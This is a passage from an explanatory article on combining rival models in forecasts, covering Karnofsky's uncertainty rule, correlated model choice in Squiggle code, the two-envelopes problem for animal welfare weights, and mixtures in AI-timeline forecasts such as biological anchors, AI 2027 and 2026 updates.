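- A one-in-10,000 chance of a $20 billion company makes it worth $20,000, but the probability is a guess, and her range runs from $20 to $20 million.
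- The record of investors like her suggests $1,454.
- Two friends' opinions suggest about $500.

The combined distribution has a median of $960. If the start-up model's estimate rose to an absurd $10^50 and became correspondingly more uncertain, the median would fall slightly, to $896. If the model instead became more reliable, with an 80% chance that the true figure is at least $10,000, the median would rise to $6,569.

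An equal-weight mixture of the original three distributions would have a median of about $600 and a mean of about $150 trillion. The mean is so high because the first model's curve has an enormous upper tail. Karnofsky knew that such fat-tailed curves produce unrealistic means, so he used medians.

The main application is to claims like "a donation to this charity will save 10^50 lives". Someone unsure how to judge this might give it a one-in-a-million chance, to avoid sounding overconfident, and conclude that the donation saves 10^44 lives on average. A mixture gives little protection, because a model with this estimate contributes 10^42 lives even at a weight of 1%. Under Karnofsky's rule, a guess this uncertain is nearly flat over a huge range, so it leaves the other models' estimates almost unchanged. Karnofsky doesn't conclude that people should ignore long shots, and considers work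 against global catastrophes promising.

The rule fails if a model is precise but wrong. In the example with 1,000 and 1, the low estimate dominates the result because its standard deviation is only 1. If there is a 5% chance that this model leaves out something essential, that standard deviation is far too small, and the rule discards the possibility that matters most. Like averaging, the rule suits noisy estimates of one quantity better than rival models.

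### When separate mixtures choose different models

Many estimates need the models' answers to more than one question. Suppose that under model A a project costs 1 and brings a benefit of 1, while under model B both figures are 10. The ratio of benefit to cost is 1 whichever model is right. But a forecaster might write:

```
cost = mx(1, 10)
benefit = mx(1, 10)
benefit / cost
```

Each call to `mx` picks a model independently, so half the draws combine one model's cost with the other's benefit. The ratio is 1 in half the draws, 10 in a quarter and 0.1 in a quarter, for a mean of about 3, which neither model gives.

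The simplest cure is to finish the calculation within each model and mix only the results, as in `mx(benefitA / costA, benefitB / costB)`. If later steps need the cost and the benefit separately, the forecaster can make one random choice of model and use it throughout:

```
useA = SampleSet.map(uniform(0, 1), {|u| u < 0.5 ? 1 : 0})
cost = useA * 1 + (1 - useA) * 10
benefit = useA * 1 + (1 - useA) * 10
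benefit / cost
```

Here `useA` is a list of ones and zeros, and both lines read it at the same positions, so the ratio is always 1.

The same problem affects anyone who uses two of Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges together. If a program draws a pig's range and a chicken's range independently from their nine-model mixtures, it uses the same model for both only one time in nine. A forum reader noticed this and suggested picking the model first, then drawing both ranges from it. The team had considered something similar, but worried that it would put too much trust in the models, since each is one of many ways to turn a theory of welfare into numbers.

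They suggested sorting both lists of draws from lowest to highest and pairing them in order, which should roughly match the models. The reader objected that this makes the two ranges perfectly correlated, even though much of the uncertainty is about which traits each species has. One of the researchers agreed that picking the model first is best for anyone who can work with the code.

Ignoring a shared model can make results too wide or too narrow. If a cost and a benefit are each equally likely to be 1 or 10, their difference is always zero when they share a model, but has a standard deviation of 6.4 when they are drawn independently. Their sum has a standard deviation of 9 with a shared model and 6.4 with independent draws. Independent draws therefore overstate the uncertainty about switching from chicken to pork, and understate the uncertainty about the total harm of eating both.

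Links between inputs can matter even more. The cross-cause model draws all its inputs independently, but Rethink Priorities notes that if efforts to prevent extinction were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, the expected value of those efforts might be massively negative.

### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose a chicken's welfare counts either 0.01 or 1 times as much as a human's, with equal probability. The average is 0.505, so a chicken counts about half as much as a human. If the chicken is the unit instead, a human counts either 100 or 1 times as much as a chicken. That averages 50.5, so a chicken counts 1/50.5, or about 0.02, as much as a human. The two answers differ by a factor of about 25, even though they come from the same beliefs.

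The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. If yours holds x, the other holds either 2x or x/2, which average 1.25x. It therefore seems that you should swap, and then swap back by the same reasoning. The mistake is that x stands for a different sum in each case. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, applied the puzzle to people who are unsure whether large brains count for more than small ones.

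*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (St. Jules, 2024) discusses a version of the problem that Karnofsky published in 2018, about dividing money between an "animal-inclusive" and a "human-centric" view. Suppose improving a chicken's life is worth at least 1% as much as improving a human's on the first view, and nothing on the second. With a 10% probability on the animal-inclusive view, a chicken is worth at least 0.1% of a human in expectation, which is enough to justify a lot of spending on chickens. But if value is measured in chickens instead, a human is worth at most 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so even a 10% probability on the human-centric view is enough to favour spending on humans.

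The same problem affects the welfare ranges. In human units, adding the neuron-count model lowers the mean for chickens only from 0.37 to 0.33. In chicken units, the neuron-count model makes one human worth 410 chickens. Even at a weight of one ninth, this raises the average above 45 chickens per human, so a chicken would count for at most about 0.02 of a human.

St. Jules argues for averaging in human units, because people know human experience directly but are unsure how a chicken's compares with it. Similarly, someone who knows what a dollar buys but not what a foreign coin is worth should average in dollars. The argument is persuasive when the uncertainty is about facts, such as how intensely chickens feel pain. It is weaker when the rival views disagree about what makes anything valuable, because then human welfare may not be a fixed unit either. St. Jules accepts that limit, and until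 late 2023 opposed such comparisons altogether.

Another way to avoid this problem is to use a summary that doesn't depend on the unit, such as the median or the geometric mean. In the chicken example, the geometric mean is 0.1 whichever animal is the unit. But neither summary is an expected value, and the geometric mean is zero if any model gives zero.

A third option is to combine decisions instead of values. The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May, assigns probabilities to several worldviews, each with its own moral weights and attitude to risk. The fund uses nine methods to divide the budget based on these, then takes a weighted average of the results. One method is Nash bargaining, which in its standard form maximises the product of the worldviews' gains, so multiplying one worldview's units by 100 doesn't change the resulting division.

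### Squiggle AI

QURI's Squiggle AI uses a language model to turn a question in plain English into a cost-effectiveness model, typically 100 to 200 lines of Squiggle. It has no special method for model uncertainty, but QURI advises users to generate two to four versions of each model, because different runs often reach very different results. QURI also warns that the outputs are often highly overconfident and leave out important considerations, even though the language model's instructions include warnings about this.

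A user could combine the versions with `mx`, but that wouldn't correct an error they share. When Gooen ran the tool on a European rule about attaching caps to plastic bottles, two versions both gave a cost of about €5.1 billion and a benefit of 30 to 3,000 years of healthy life. Gooen thought the cost was reasonable as a first pass, but called the benefit estimates "wildly overconfident" if they were meant to cover sea life.

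## How are mixtures used in AI-timeline forecasts?

An AI-timeline forecast assigns probabilities to the dates when AI might reach some milestone, such as doing all the coding at a leading AI company. Many of the best-known forecasts are mixtures, though forecasters built them in spreadsheets and Python rather than with Squiggle's `mx` function.

### Biological anchors and semi-informative priors

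In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra had six ways to estimate this, each anchored to something in biology, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, trained on tasks with quick feedback | 20% |
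| The same, with slower feedback | 30% |
| The same, with very slow feedback | 15% |
| A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Computation in all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution | 10% |
| None of these | 10% |

Cotra then projected when somebody could afford each amount of computation. The median date was about 2050, and two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040. The last row is a catch-all for the amount of computation, but the dates also depend on projections of chip prices, spending and better algorithms, which all six anchors share. If those projections are too slow, every component's dates are too late, and changing the weights can't correct the error.

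Progress has since been faster than even much newer forecasts predicted. In January 2026, the best AI model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert five hours, and Cotra's median forecast was that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a new model had reached roughly 12 hours by March, though the measurement was very noisy (5 to 66 hours).

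Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" forecasts human-level AI without considering how AI works. It treats each year of research since 1956, or each increase in researchers or computing power, as a trial that could have produced human-level AI and didn't. Davidson weighted several versions of this model, then updated the weights to reflect that no such AI had been built yet. This reduced the weight of versions that gave early success a higher probability. The resulting probability of human-level AI by 2036 was about 8%.

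In 2023 the research group Epoch AI reviewed timeline models like these and had its staff assign subjective weights to them. The models gave very different dates. The semi-informative priors had a median after 2100, while the forecasting group Samotsvety, which relied on judgement, had a median of 2043. Epoch also found that judgement-based forecasts tended to agree with models based on how AI is built. The forecasters had probably read those models, so giving weight to both probably counts some of the same evidence twice.

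### Three growth curves in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind it, estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". This AI could do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

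Their simpler method extends the trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a human. In early 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Ten working years is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. Jurkovic's estimate was a month and a half, or 10 doublings.

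Lifland and Jurkovic then each assigned probabilities to three possible shapes for the trend. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes equally long. On a superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, perhaps because an AI that can manage a one-month project needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one. On a subexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% more time than the last. Lifland gave these curves probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, in that order, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. The program picks a curve at random, using these probabilities, for each simulated future, just as `mx` picks a component for each draw.

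The stripped-down version in Squiggle is short:

```
n = 16.3
doubling = lognormal({p10: 2.5, p90: 9})
super = doubling * (1 - 0.9^n) / 0.1
expo = doubling * n
sub = doubling * (1.1^n - 1) / 0.1
mx(super, expo, sub, [0.45, 0.45, 0.1])
```

The second line is Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for the doubling time, in months, and its median is 4.7. The medians of the three components are 39, 77 and 177 months. Counting from March 2025, the mixture responds to the weights as follows:

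| Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential | Chance by the end of 2027 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 4% | January 2032 |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 19% | March 2030 |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 34% | September 2028 |

So changing the weight on one curve, which is based on a few data points and an intuition about long projects, can move the median by more than three years and the near-term probability by a factor of eight. The tail depends mostly on the weight on the subexponential curve. With Lifland's weights, the chance of waiting beyond 2039 is about 7%, and about 70% of that comes from this curve. The weights matter less with Jurkovic's shorter horizon, where the components' medians are only 31, 47 and 75 months.

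The full simulation also includes uncertainty about the horizon required, an adjustment of a few months for cost and speed, and a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The loop is the main reason Lifland's published median was August 2027 rather than 2030.

The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI masters a set of research-engineering tasks called RE-Bench. It then adds time for each remaining difficulty, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. Lifland gave this method more weight than the first. He and Jurkovic used judgement to make their final forecasts, considering both methods and outside factors. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch made their own estimates.

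| April 2025: median year and 80% interval | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Final forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The two methods overlap heavily. Benchmarks and gaps reuses METR's doubling time for one of its largest gaps, with the same probabilities for the three curves, and both methods include the research feedback loop. Benchmarks and gaps also includes an allowance for unknown difficulties, with a median of 5.5 months in Lifland's version. But this allowance only adds a delay to each simulated future. Unlike a catch-all component, it doesn't cover the chance that the whole structure is wrong.

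### Did the curves cover the real disagreement?

A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized the model's structure, and readers who ran the code found that the current time horizon hardly affected the result. This is because the curve is superexponential. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first, or 47 months at the median doubling time. The time horizon would therefore become infinite in early 2029, whatever its starting value.

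If the best AI of early 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the superhuman coder would arrive 28 months later on the exponential curve but only four months later on the superexponential one. Because the superexponential curve has 40% to 45% of the weight and gives the earliest dates, it largely determines the early half of the forecast.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project behind *AI 2027*, accepted that the critic had found some mistakes and paid a $500 bounty. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. Lifland replied that the weights should change with the starting horizon, so someone who assumes a much shorter horizon should also think superexponential growth less likely. That is fair, but it means the original 45% was valid only for one starting horizon. Lifland had already revised the model in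 May 2025 so that the chance of superexponential growth starts lower and rises as the horizon lengthens.

This change delayed the time-horizon model's median by five months. A better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which applied to every curve, delayed it by 13 months. Together with smaller changes, these moved Lifland's medians to February 2029 for the time-horizon model and March 2030 for the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a coding error in the research feedback loop that made the model's median about nine months too early. In their example, AI that should have been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.9 at the halfway point sped it up by a factor of 3.1.

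The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the difference came from lower expectations of how far AI would speed up research before then. The three curves covered a real disagreement, but the largest revisions came from changing assumptions that all three shared, for which the forecast had no rival component.

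The new model replaces the choice among curves with a parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Model uncertainty thus becomes partly parameter uncertainty, but it matters just as much. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this one parameter could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons.

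In his final forecast of April 2025, Lifland set his median at 2030 rather than the December 2028 his preferred model gave, to allow for unknown errors in the modelling. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth than the model's date. FutureSearch (2025) expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

### Three methods inside one model

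The clearest use of a mixture is in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), which forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each forecaster weighted three methods of estimating how capable such an AI must be, and the program combined the results in a weighted mixture.

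One method uses time horizons, and another uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The third uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It got the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder would provide, although uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon.

A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

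After adjusting the model's results by judgement, the three forecasters gave these dates for an automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

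The model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. As part of the adjustment, Halstead cut these to 60% and 80% because they felt too confident. Giving one eighth of the weight to a catch-all component with all its probability after 2035 would have almost the same effect.

A mixture of the three people's forecasts would be much less sensitive to the weights than the mixture of growth curves was. For January 2030, Kokotajlo's chance is just under 90%, Halstead's is 60% and Lifland's is 50%, so an equal mixture gives about 66%. Giving Lifland half the weight and the others a quarter each lowers that to 62%. The weights make little difference at that date because the forecasts overlap so much, but they would matter far more for the chance of a wait beyond 2050.

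Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods had "independently" given basically the same answer, which made him slightly more confident. This deserves some scepticism because, according to the AI Futures Project, the methods differ mainly in how they set the capability needed for an automated coder. All three share the rest of the model, including how fast capabilities grow and how AI speeds up research. The same people also chose the inputs, and the team acknowledges that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs.

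A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If k estimates have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three methods with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and at a correlation of 0.8 they provide less than 1.2 would. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but it is probably high because the methods share machinery.

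A mixture doesn't become narrower just because its components agree, so it avoids the worst form of this mistake. But if they agree because they share an assumption, the mixture leaves out the uncertainty about that assumption. Adding a model with a different account of how AI speeds up research would help much more than adding a fourth method to the same model.

### The November 2026 estimates

Less than three months later, new evidence conflicted with the part of the model that all three versions shared. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the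 August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The December 2025 revision had made the forecast later partly by assuming a weaker feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI progress, but the loop now looked stronger than the model had predicted.

One of their responses was to keep the old model but discard every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. This is a Bayesian update, much like cutting off a finished mixture at seven years when the event hasn't happened. The new milestone was a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland and colleagues compared the result with several simple extrapolations:

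| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's effect on research speed per unit of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Researchers' self-reported productivity gains | mid-2028 |

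February 2027 is the least trustworthy of these dates. The futures that fit the evidence had very low probability under the model, and the update assumes that the model's structure is sound even though the same evidence gives reason to doubt it. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the speed-up to be 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because the acceleration in the remaining futures was less abrupt.

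The other rows are not independent confirmation either, because several rely on data from inside Anthropic and METR's report was the largest single influence on the final forecasts. If METR's figure is too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Three days later, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these updates but worried that some people were overreacting. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

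These forecasts concern different milestones, so their dates can't be combined directly in one mixture. An automated coder may arrive well before a superhuman AI researcher, so a mixture of dates for both wouldn't be a forecast of either milestone.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* recommends that people outside these debates adopt a broad distribution instead of siding with the short- or long-timelines camp, since experts have disagreed for so long. A linear pool of their forecasts is an easy way to get one, but its centre depends on whom the pool includes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the 18 months before October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI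 companies had generally been slightly too optimistic. A pool made up mostly of superforecasters and AI experts would also have underestimated progress, whatever weights it gave them.
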